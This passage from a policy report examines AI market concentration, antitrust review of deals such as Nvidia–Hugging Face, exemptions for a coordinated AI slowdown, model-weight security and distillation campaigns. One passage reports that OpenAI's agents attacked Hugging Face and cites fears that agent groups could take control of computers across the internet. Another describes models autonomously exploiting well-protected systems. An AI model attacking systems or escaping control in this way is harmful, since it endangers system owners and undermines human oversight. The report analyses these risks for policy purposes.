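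Companies may also behave better because they fear a lawsuit. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while several authorities were examining the partnership. Counting only finished cases therefore understates what the law achieves by an unknown amount.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Enforcement in AI has so far focused on companies that supply developers and distribute their models. The largest pending deal is Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. DOJ officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

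Nvidia could harm rival chip makers if Hugging Face's tools worked best on Nvidia's chips, or if the site made models designed for other chips less prominent. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes a related worry that developers would become tied to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and neutral between types of hardware. MLex, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, expects that promise to become the central issue in the antitrust reviews.

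The Booking judgment could help opponents of the deal in Europe. Booking was dominant in online hotel reservations but not in flights. The Commission feared that Booking would use flight customers to strengthen its position in hotel reservations, and the General Court accepted this reasoning for the first time. Nvidia would likewise be buying a business in a neighbouring market that could strengthen its position in chips.

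The deal probably adds less to the risk of a capability monopoly than its price suggests. Developers can put the same files on another site, and people who have already downloaded a model keep it. Nvidia also benefits when many developers need chips, so it has little reason to help one of them eliminate the rest. The greater danger is that more companies would depend on Nvidia for compute. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations told European authorities that Europe might replace its dependence on others' models with dependence on one company's chips.

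The DOJ is also continuing a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. NDTV reports that officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. When chips are scarce, a larger allocation can be worth more than a discount. A company that used its power over one product to sell another in this way might break the law even if its chips were the best available. But the inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit. In July 2026, France's competition authority said its own investigation of Nvidia was almost complete, nearly three years after French officials searched the company's offices (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

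### Deals below the European thresholds

The Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of annual turnover in the EU. Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million a year worldwide, according to Bologa, so its sale would not ordinarily qualify. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a young AI company, which may have valuable researchers or methods long before it has many customers.

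National authorities can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. In its 2024 ruling on Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test company Grail, the Court of Justice said the Commission can't accept such a referral from a country that lacks the power to review the deal itself. But several countries let their authorities "call in" deals below the usual thresholds. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia Run:ai acquisition* explains that these powers could let the Commission keep reviewing small but important acquisitions.

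Italy used its power to ask the European Commission to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies manage their AI chips. Silicon Republic's *EU investigates Nvidia acquisition of Run:ai over competition risk* (2024) reported in November 2024 that the Commission would grant the request. The Commission approved the deal without conditions the next month, but Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review it. An EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

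If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review the Hugging Face deal and others like it, though national authorities could still investigate under their own laws. If the Commission wins, that will confirm it can review such deals, but it must still be willing to block them. Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* called for much more aggressive enforcement after the Run:ai approval, arguing that the acquisition would help Nvidia build another barrier around its chip business.

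### Cloud partnerships, Microsoft and Arm

A cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights such as a share of the developers' revenue and a say in some decisions, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the developers to change suppliers, leave other developers short of compute and engineers, and give the cloud companies access to confidential technical information.

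The last of these could raise the catch-up rate, because a cloud company with its own models might learn from its partner. The partnerships have also financed the two developers that have most often led the frontier, so banning the partnerships from the start might have left Google with less competition. The FTC report did not conclude that any partnership was illegal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

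Regulators have separately examined Microsoft's cloud business. In late 2024, the FTC reportedly opened a broad investigation that covered Microsoft's terms for using its software on other clouds. The CMA concluded in July 2025 that such terms disadvantaged Amazon and Google. In November 2025, the Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though they don't meet the usual size criteria. These inquiries could help smaller developers get compute on fair terms, but they would do little about a developer that owns its data centres.

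The FTC is also reportedly investigating Arm, which designs the basic plans for processors that many other companies build. According to Bologa, the concern is that Arm might use its control over those plans to gain an advantage as it starts competing in data-centre chips itself. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm for $40 billion, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase about two months later. Without that suit, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, might now own designs that its rivals depend on.

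### Hiring the staff in place of buying the company

A large company can also hire a start-up's leading staff and license its technology without taking the rest of the business. Lawyers call this a reverse acqui-hire. Section 7 covers purchases of shares or assets, and the notification rules generally don't cover job offers or a non-exclusive licence. The start-up remains legally independent, but it may no longer be much of a competitor.

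US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the DOJ and FTC about such deals, citing Meta's $14.3 billion agreement with Scale AI and Google's $2.4 billion agreement with the programming start-up Windsurf. Nvidia's deal with Groq is harder to classify because reports of it differ. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* says that Nvidia bought the company for $20 billion, while NDTV describes an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Either way, Nvidia gained a competitor's chief executive and other important staff.

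The CMA has shown that merger law can cover these arrangements. In 2024, it examined a deal in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and obtained a licence to use its models. The CMA decided that the team and its knowledge were enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger, but approved it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The Commission also thought the deal was a merger, but dropped the matter when the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling.

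Hiring from the leader helps followers catch up, but a leader that hires the best team from a follower gains ideas and slows a rival. A ban on all such deals would also affect engineers who want to move, and might discourage investors who hope to sell their companies. AEI's *In AI Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* cites research suggesting that start-ups innovate more when they hope to be bought by a large technology company, and that other companies often use and cite acquired technologies more after the purchase. That is a fair argument against a general ban, but it doesn't apply well to a leader buying one of its few close rivals.

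### Whether to break up, regulate or wait

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sees little need for intervention among model developers, whose competition he calls "pretty ferocious". In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he points to the almost weekly release of new models and says the cost of building a competitive one seems to be falling. He is more worried about chips, energy and construction, where existing monopolists could squeeze developers or companies could buy control.

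Ferguson's view fits the public evidence on both markets. But releases reveal little about what developers keep for themselves, and falling costs help followers more than would-be leaders. When the interviewer asked whether four or five leading laboratories were enough, Ferguson wouldn't give a number. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that the industry will become less competitive over time and warns that a country dependent on a few similar systems would be more vulnerable to technological surprises.

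Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act before the industry consolidates further. Among other measures, they propose structural separation, which would prevent a company from operating at two levels of the industry, such as cloud computing and AI models. In 1906, Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway could charge competing producers more for transport. A separated cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. However, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its models, and developers could lose some of their richest investors.

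Another proposal is utility rules, which could require a leader to offer its best model to everyone on fair terms. Rivals could then at least buy access to it. The rules would also have to cover models used only inside the company, or a developer could avoid them by not selling access.

Goldstein and Salib object that the proposals conflict, since utility rules would leave a dominant provider in place, while a public competitor or money for new entrants would be meant to end its dominance. They also doubt that government money would add much competition when private investment is already so large. A state-backed laboratory would have to bid for the same chips and engineers as private firms, and they cite rumours of $100 million pay packages at Meta. If market power in AI does appear, they would prefer to do nothing about it for now.

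Waiting is reasonable if followers continue to catch up within months, because a mistaken rule could do more harm than a brief monopoly. But waiting could be a serious mistake if a lead starts to help the leader get further ahead. Narechania and Sitaraman argue for acting early because an established monopolist would have more power to resist regulation. The Google case supports them on timing, since an authority that waited for clear proof of a lasting AI monopoly might need another five years to obtain a remedy. It would also need to prove improper conduct. A statute requiring structural separation would remove the need for that proof, but the legislature would have to act before it knew whether a monopoly was coming.

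Regulators could take a middle course by blocking purchases of close rivals, watching exclusive contracts for chips and cloud capacity, and otherwise leaving developers to compete. Most of this needs no new law. It could keep several companies in the race, though one could still win it through research.

### If the AI boom ends

The number of competitors could also fall if investors stop funding their losses. The former telecommunications regulator Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. This seems plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investment, while Google can pay for its research from its other businesses.

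Under an exception in American merger law, a company may be able to buy a competitor that is about to fail, if the competitor can't reorganise and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less without finding one. The exception exists because closing the business would reduce competition anyway. A weaker rival might be willing to buy the failing company in an ordinary year, but in a general crash the weaker rivals could be short of money too, and the market leader might be the only bidder.

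Past crashes often left assets that later companies could use, such as railway lines that new owners bought cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI crash is unlikely to spread the benefits as widely, but suggests that open-weight models could be assets of this kind. If a developer had released its weights before it failed, anyone could still use its models, while its chips and researchers would probably go to whoever still had money.

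## Antitrust exemptions for AI companies that want to slow down together

Competition law keeps the leading developers independent of one another, so it could also prevent them from agreeing to slow down. A less careful rival may overtake a company that slows down alone. If rivals slow down together, each can spend more time on safety without falling behind, but their agreement would resemble a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit supply. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to waive antitrust law for some discussions between developers.

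### How a court would judge a pact

Suppose the four leading American developers sign an agreement that if any of their models can break into a well-defended company network without human help, all four will stop training larger models for six months, or until an outside auditor approves their safeguards. The auditor can inspect their data centres, and a company that cheats pays a fine. A customer then sues under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

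The customer would easily prove that an agreement exists. The court would then decide whether to condemn it automatically, under the per se rule, or to weigh its effects. Courts apply the per se rule to agreements that almost always harm competition, and in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) the Supreme Court said that the rule ordinarily covers agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. If the court saw it as a plain output restriction, the developers would lose without a chance to argue that the pause was necessary.

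However, the Court did not apply the per se rule in the NCAA case itself, because college teams can't offer a football season unless they agree on some restrictions. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so this exception doesn't obviously help them. They would do better to present the pause as a small part of a joint research project. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

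If the court did weigh the effects, it would apply the "rule of reason". The customer would first have to show substantial harm to competition, for instance that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. The developers would then have to show a benefit to competition, and the customer could still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit.

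Safety may not count as a benefit of this kind. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. The developers could argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it more, which might justify a common safety test. But most of the benefit of a pause would go to people who aren't customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders.

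A customer who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times their loss. To use invented numbers, if a six-month pause cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, the total loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. The largest developers could afford that, but the court could also order them to end the pause.

### How the design changes the risk

Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The table shows Felstead's view of the legal risk of different versions of the scheme, along with each version's likely effect on the race.

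| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test stops another's work | Could be strong if every leading developer signs |
| Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may apply the per se rule | Strong if they can detect cheating |
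| A statute requires developers to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Binds unwilling companies too, but only where the law applies |

Inspections, notices and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The private arrangements most likely to work therefore carry the most legal risk for developers.

### Amodei's request

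Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to training compute or to the use of AI to improve AI. Developers might also agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass certain tests before its developer can continue.

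Amodei wrote that, for companies to coordinate, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Such a waiver might let developers discuss a limit but not adopt one. The companies may since have asked for more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

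Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours of the essay's publication on 12 September, but their support was fairly vague. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and neither endorsed the whole plan.

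Altman soon added that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that these talks seemed to be about general safety cooperation rather than a slowdown. If so, Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, because sharing a safety technique carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow development.

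On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are false. The plaintiffs will probably struggle to persuade a court that "Dario is right" was a promise to do anything. But a public call to slow down led to a lawsuit in only six days, which supports Felstead's point that legal risk discourages companies from cooperating.

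### What officials and Congress have done

Three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he called this his personal opinion. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate.

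Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging and offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the DOJ was considering new guidance, and two former enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, thought existing law was enough. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown itself, and quotes China's Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly at the frontier.

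Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a small exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported an effort to pass an AI exemption as part of the annual defence bill, and Asianet Newsable cites an unnamed source who said the Banks–Schiff proposal was already in the bill. It is unclear whether the proposal will become law. Even if it does, an exemption for sharing information would not protect a promise to stop training.

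Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limits itself. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's supporters hoped for a hearing in November. That month, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would go further, with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still found it unclear what Congress would do about AI.

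### The withdrawn guidelines

Companies also no longer have the general guidance on collaborating with competitors that the DOJ and FTC issued in 2000. It included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally not challenge. Joint research could qualify if at least three other independent groups had comparable resources and incentives to do similar work.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and accepted comments until May. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from July, reports that they had not yet issued a replacement. It also mentions a proposal to protect research collaborations whose members have no more than 25% of the market.

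Neither test would help the leading developers much. If four of them slowed down together, it would be hard to find three others at a similar level, and the four would probably have far more than 25% of the market. The old safety zones also excluded agreements that were illegal per se. Reissuing the guidelines would therefore mainly help with joint testing and research. To help with a pause, the agencies would have to explain when they would weigh the pause's effects instead of condemning it automatically.

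Another model is the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking antitrust law. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify warning its rivals about a newly discovered way to defeat safeguards. The statement doesn't cover release dates or the pace of development.

### Designs for an exemption

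Companies that want to slow down may keep going because they can't trust one another to do the same. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law can deter useful cooperation even if the companies would eventually win in court.

Official guidance can't fully remove this fear. It describes how the DOJ and FTC intend to act, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue, and judges don't have to follow it. A statutory safe harbour could protect companies that meet its conditions from those suits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to weigh the effects of joint research ventures, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the members notify the agencies. But it doesn't generally protect agreements that restrict the members' separate research, and a pause would restrict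 that research.

Congress should define exactly what a new exemption covers. Sharing reports of dangerous incidents needs much less protection than limiting training compute, and neither requires companies to discuss prices or customers. If Congress wants to permit a pause, it should say so, because a vague exemption for "safety" could protect ordinary collusion without reassuring the companies that most need it.

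Government supervision would help prevent companies from using an exemption to shut out competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. A similar law for AI could require officials to attend the companies' meetings and approve each limit before it took effect. The officials would need enough expertise to judge whether a limit addressed a real danger or only held back a competitor.

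The exemption could also require the companies to publish their agreements and let smaller developers object. They would have to keep some technical details secret, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, but they could still disclose the limits and who must obey them. Finally, the exemption could expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it, because a limit that seems sensible for one generation of models may be pointless for the next. However, developers might prepare large training runs for the day the limit ends.

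Bologa reports that almost none of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 wanted Congress to write an exemption. Many preferred guidance, including prompt answers to companies that describe a plan and ask whether the government would challenge it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room than the argument over a waiver suggests. That is a good reason not to exempt joint testing, but a weaker reason not to exempt the hypothetical pause, which could easily fail in court even if the government approved of it.

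### The cartel objection

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Others object mainly to who would be in charge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, argued that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

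A slowdown could let the leading company keep first place while spending less, so even an insincere leader would have an obvious reason to support one. A sincere leader might make the same proposal, so Anthropic's position doesn't tell us much about Amodei's motives. An exemption has to work even if some of the people using it are insincere. One expert the Chamber consulted warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

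*The "Safety" Cartel* applies this concern to the release thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share. If the three agreed that a model must pass 500 expensive tests before release, each could pay for them, but a start-up with a safer model might not be able to. A company that helps set the threshold can influence when a rival can release its product.

The same article criticises Project Glasswing, a consortium in which companies use Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members share sensitive technical information, and only they received access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any public model. The article cites a ProMarket analysis that found a possible violation of section 1.

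This case seems weaker than the case against shared thresholds. A company may generally choose its own customers, so the plaintiffs would need to show that Anthropic and the members agreed to restrain competition, for example by keeping the members' rivals out. There is also a good reason to let defenders use such a model before attackers can. Yet Glasswing let one company decide who could use an exceptional capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similarly large improvement in cyberattack skills that April, so Anthropic didn't keep that power for long. Anthropic could have kept it longer if its rivals had agreed to wait.

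### Whether coordination makes a single actor more likely

How a joint slowdown affects the lead depends on what the companies agree to limit. In the simple model's starting case, the leader is four months ahead. If everyone develops at half speed but followers still close an eighth of the lead each month, the lead falls to two months of ordinary progress, although followers at half speed still need four calendar months to cover it. If only the leader slows, to the followers' own speed, its lead halves about every five and a half months.

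Limits on using AI to improve AI could help more. They would reduce k, the extra speed the leader gains from being ahead. If k is 0.15 and the catch-up rate is 0.125, the lead grows without limit. If a pact reduces k to 0.1, the lead settles at 20 months, which is still very large, but followers can eventually match the leader if it stops improving or makes a mistake.

An agreement to delay releases could widen the leader's advantage. The leader could keep improving its secret model and using it for research, while followers would have less of its work to learn from. That would lower their catch-up rate, and even a small drop can make the lead grow without limit. A safety agreement that restricts public releases but not internal development could therefore help create the capability monopoly it was meant to make less dangerous.

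A pact could also produce a single dominant developer if one member cheats. If three companies stop for six months and a fourth secretly continues at its usual pace, it gains six months on them. Inspectors would have to check training runs and internal use as well as released models. Chinese developers outside the pact could also catch up during the pause. That would make an American company's monopoly less likely, but it might lead the American companies to abandon the pact.

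Companies sometimes race because they fear that a rival will gain permanent control, and thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own effort to lead encourages others to race. A verifiable pact would reduce that pressure. On balance, a verified limit on training and AI-driven research probably makes a monopoly by one company less likely, while an unsupervised agreement about releases probably makes it more likely. Such an agreement could also let the established companies control the frontier jointly, even if none could do so alone.

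Supervision reduces that danger but gives more power to the supervisor. If one government office had to approve how fast every American developer could proceed, the office could favour one company or demand access to the models in return for approval.

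## Whether copy protection keeps a model with its owner

An agreement to slow down would achieve little if outsiders could copy the most capable models. Film and music companies have tried for decades to stop people copying their products, mostly without success. AI developers can protect their models better as long as the weights stay on their own machines, but thieves may still break into those machines, and rivals can learn a lot from a model's answers.

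### Why locks on films and music fail

Digital rights management (DRM) uses technical locks to restrict copying or use of a digital file after the seller has handed it over. A film DVD, for example, contains the film in encrypted form, and the player contains the key. The customer needs both to watch the film, so the customer has both at home. Someone with enough skill can then decrypt the film and make unencrypted copies.

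*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft, is the classic statement of this problem. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files, from lending discs to file-sharing networks. They assumed that a few users will always be able to get a copyable version of anything sold widely, and that people with fast connections will pass it on if they find it interesting. A lock therefore needs to fail only once, which the blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called "break once, infringe anywhere". If a million people buy a film and one in 100,000 unlocks it, there are ten unlocked copies, which everyone else can copy without any skill.

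Some locks are also weak because breaking one device shows people how to break all the others. DVD encryption had this weakness, and the code for removing it spread across websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although a 1998 American law prohibited such tools.

Biddle and colleagues thought that even a weak lock can work well if people can share files only within small, isolated groups. They also noted that existing locks typically lasted months or years, though mostly on material few people wanted to copy. Six months of protection is worth little to a company that hopes to sell a film for decades, but it is longer than most leads at the AI frontier.

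### Why a hosted model is different

The darknet argument covers works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. Biddle and colleagues exclude military and industrial secrets, which a closed frontier model more closely resembles. The customer sends a question to the developer's servers and receives an answer, while the weights stay on those servers. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI has said that it offers its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights and source code.

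The comparison with DRM holds for a model that runs on the customer's own device. A phone that runs a model offline has to store the weights and decrypt them, just as a DVD player has to decrypt the film. An open-weight model has no copy protection to break, because the developer has published the weights.

Sharing weights with a limited group falls between keeping them private and publishing them. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model.

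A leaked frontier model would still spread less freely than a film or song. Most computers could play music by 2002, but few people own enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3, so a leak would at first mainly help companies and governments with data centres.

### How developers protect the weights

If a developer sells only a model's answers, customers never hold a copy of the model, but the developer's staff and cloud provider may still be able to reach one. Developers therefore also encrypt the stored weights. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra and tightened access to them.

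Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while the model is running, because ordinary chips have to decrypt them to calculate an answer. Confidential computing is meant to fill this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip that even the machine's operator can't read. The chip receives the key only after a digital signature shows that it is genuine and running approved software. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to offer this.

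Confidential computing resembles DRM in that it may have to protect a model from whoever owns the machine. But an attacker has much less opportunity to tamper with hardware in a guarded data centre than in a home. Researchers have found flaws in several designs, so confidential computing makes sense as an additional layer of protection, but relying on it alone would be risky.

Developers can also limit how quickly data leaves the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it does this. At one megabyte a second, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 16 days to leave, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limit need not slow the model's ordinary answers much, because they are so small.

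*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, is the standard guide to such measures. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a publication of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

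| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
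| SL5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can reasonably promise SL3, which it could reach with good commercial security and strict rules for its own staff. It probably couldn't reach SL5 without help from its own government, because that level would require protection against agencies that can intercept equipment before delivery or recruit its employees.

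### How secure the laboratories are

No leading developer has published an independent assessment that places it at one of these levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that this information is not public and that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A laptop is hard to defend even at SL3, though the speaker thought developers would probably confine weights increasingly to data centres.

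Developers have been tightening their security. In July 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* described offline systems for proprietary technology, fingerprint scans at office doors and a network that blocks outside connections unless someone approves them. Anthropic said the protections it introduced in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. If they work as intended, they provide roughly SL3 security.

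No outsider is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence of good security, because a state that stole them would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

The attackers are also getting more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company's model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with such a model might carry out attacks that would have required a state in 2024. RAND defined its security levels by attackers' staff and budgets, so a laboratory could in effect drop a level even if its defences stayed the same. AI can also help the laboratory find its own flaws, but the laboratory would have to repair them before anyone else used them.

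Methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 kinds of attack on the techniques and know-how behind advanced models. A company can keep the weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and its staff's memories, and a thief may learn one from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Someone who steals only the weights can run and adapt that model but may not know how to build the next one, while a rival with the methods and enough compute can do both.

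### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, the follower sends a very large number of questions to the leader's model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. It can do this without entering the leader's systems. It can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write practice problems for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do so without permission.

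In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google's threat researchers reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt over the summer to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved was working together.

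The table adds a further accusation from Anthropic, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes.

| Accuser and date of report | Accused | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
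| Anthropic, September 2026, via Tom's Hardware | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests passed to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts |
| OpenAI, September 2026, via The Tribune | A core group linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in two days |

These figures count attempts and are weak evidence of what the followers gained. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. But DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February report. Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and China's government has also rejected the accusations. The accusers also have commercial reasons to accuse their competitors of copying.

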